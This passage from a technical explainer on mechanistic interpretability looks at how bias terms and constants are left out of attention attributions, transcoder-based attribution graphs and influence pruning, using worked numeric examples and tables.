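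A list that omits the bias would miss this tendency. For example, if the "correct answer" feature adds 2 to the score through the query-side bias and 1 through the multiple-choice features, and both wrong options score zero, the head gives the correct option 91% of its attention. Without the bias, the calculation would give 58%, and the head would appear to attend to correct answers only in multiple-choice questions.

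The bias on the key side can cause the opposite mistake. Without RoPE, its product with a given query feature is the same for every key. A list of products sorted by size can therefore start with one that has no effect on attention, such as the 6 in the three-key example. Comparing the products across keys would reveal this. Kamath and colleagues say their method doesn't yet automatically identify the important effects of competition between tokens.

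The "overall inclination" also depends on where the SAE stores constants. Suppose a quiz feature is usually inactive, like the feature for French text described earlier, and each unit of it on the query side adds 1 to the score of a correct answer. If the decoder bias equals the activation mean and so contains one unit of the feature's direction, the list will show the bias adding 1 to the score of every correct answer, even when the attending token has nothing to do with a quiz. Other entries cancel this 1, but the bias's entry suggests a preference that doesn't exist. But if training has put a real constant into an always-active feature, the constant appears in that feature's entry, and the bias's entry may be close to zero.

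Kamath and colleagues tested the multiple-choice mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to wrong ones. These interventions test whether the feature draws the heads' attention, but not whether the query-side bias is the reason. A more direct test would compare the heads' attention scores for correct answers across many unrelated attending tokens. If the heads have a general inclination to attend to correct answers, it should appear for nearly all of these tokens.

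### Graphs without a bias node

An *attribution graph* shows how the parts of a model combine to produce its prediction on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds these graphs with *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It holds the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed at their values for that prompt, so each feature's pre-activation is a linear function of earlier activations. The graph has nodes for active features, token embeddings, output logits, and errors, which contain whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct, but it has no node for biases. An edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects them.

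Ameisen and colleagues state that a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. This is consistent with their transcoder equations, which contain no biases. The transcoders replace the encoder bias with JumpReLU, a function that returns a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 4 in place of its bias, the example neuron would output 7.5 on (11, 2), the sum of its two incoming edges, 5.5 and 2.

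Without a decoder bias, always-active features or error nodes have to account for a constant in an MLP layer's output. The sparsity penalty on an always-active feature is fairly small, because the penalty levels off as the activation grows and so can't exceed a fixed amount per token.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that makes these graphs for models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Its transcoders have encoder and decoder biases, but its graphs have the same four kinds of node. An error node is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction, and that reconstruction includes the decoder bias. By these definitions, the decoder bias belongs to neither the features nor the error.

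| Constant | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Query and key biases | Fixed attention weights |
| Biases inside the MLP layer | The MLP output, which the features, decoder bias and error node reproduce together |
| Decoder bias of an earlier transcoder | No node |
| Encoder bias of the target feature | No node |
| Attention output bias and LayerNorm offset, if the model has them | No node |

The attention output bias can also include the value biases, as described earlier. Attention may soon need less separate treatment. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, has announced a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that lets circuit graphs trace attention scores too.

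Suppose the example neuron is a transcoder feature with an encoder bias of −4. On the input (11, 2), suppose earlier decoder biases supply 10 of the 11 units of x1, one feature supplies the remaining unit, and another feature supplies x2. The incoming edges from these two features are 0.5 and 2, which add up to 2.5, but the pre-activation is 3.5. The edges leave out the constants, which are 5 from the decoder biases and −4 from the encoder bias. These add up to 1, the neuron's effective bias.

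Each edge still correctly measures what its source contributes while attention and normalization stay fixed. The missing constants affect any statement about shares, such as that x2 accounts for 80% of the pre-activation (2 out of 2.5). Experiments that change a feature and measure the effect on later ones are unlikely to reveal the problem, since a constant cancels when you subtract one run from another, as long as the later features stay on. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect of ablating the first feature. That supports the graphs' ranking of features but doesn't test whether the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

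Contributions to a single raw logit also include any amount added equally to every word's logit, unless one subtracts the average over the vocabulary, as described earlier. Circuit-tracer lets users trace the difference between two logits, which cancels anything the two share. Neither subtraction removes a constant that favors some words over others, such as the word-frequency offset in GPT-2 small, and this constant still has no node in the graph.

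### Invariant weights and constant contributions

An earlier method gives biases a place in the graph, at least in theory. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the contribution of feature i to a later feature j as

zᵢ · (decᵢ · encⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, decᵢ is the vector it writes, and encⱼ is the vector that feature j reads. The activation depends on the input, while the dot product in parentheses depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues call the dot product *input-invariant* and use it to study how two features interact in general, without running the model on particular texts.

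The contribution made through an input-invariant connection still depends on the feature's activation. If the dot product is 0.6 and the activation is either 0 or 5, the contribution is either 0 or 3. A bias vector fits the same formula with an activation that always equals one, so its contribution is fixed, apart from the rescaling in normalization. A feature whose activation is always close to 5 also contributes almost the same amount every time, but its activation is still an input-dependent term in the formula.

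Dunefsky and colleagues leave out the encoder bias of feature j when they derive the formula. When they trace a computation further back, they treat learned bias vectors as endpoints, like token embeddings. They say that a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges if the graph includes all paths, including those from bias terms, and the transcoders make no errors. However, their published search algorithm considers only features, attention heads and token embeddings, so a graph built exactly as published lacks the bias terms needed for this equality to hold.

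The encoder bias doesn't matter for ranking tokens by how strongly they activate a feature, because it adds the same amount to every token's score. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its embedding would activate the feature directly. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects mostly Polish surnames. But one would need the bias to work out whether "kowski" alone is enough to activate the feature.

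### How a constant node changes pruning

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it before anyone reads it. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for the target node, so that each node's incoming edges add up to one. If A is the matrix of these normalized edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

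A + A² + A³ + …

One way to prune an attribution graph is to rank its nodes by their influence on the logits and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. Adding a node for the constants changes how influence is normalized, and therefore changes the ranking.

The neuron from the previous example has incoming edges of 0.5 from the x1 feature and 2 from the x2 feature. Here it supplies three quarters of the absolute edge weight into a single logit, and an unrelated feature supplies the rest. The graph can omit the constants, show them as one node with an edge of 1, or show them as two nodes with edges of 5 and −4. The table gives each node's share of the total influence.

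| Node | No constant | One constant node | Two constant nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| x2 feature | 34.3% | 24.5% | 7.5% |
| Unrelated feature | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| x1 feature | 8.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Constants | none | 12.2% | 18.6% and 14.9% |
| Kept at 80% | Neuron, x2 feature | Neuron, x2 feature | Neuron, both constants |

With two constant nodes, pruning removes the x2 feature, the main part of the input that activates the neuron. The two constants, 5 and −4, nearly cancel, but their absolute values add up to 9, so they make up most of the neuron's normalized input. Using a single node for all constants avoids this, because the method then adds the constants before taking absolute values. A large net constant could still displace features that vary with the input.

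Another option is to leave the constants out of the ranking and report their total next to each feature. The pruned graph would then keep the x2 feature and still show that 1 of the 3.5 units comes from constants. The 80% threshold would apply only to influence from the other nodes. This method is suitable for finding which parts of a prompt led to an answer. The constants have to be included in the comparison to find out whether the model would favor that answer on almost any prompt.
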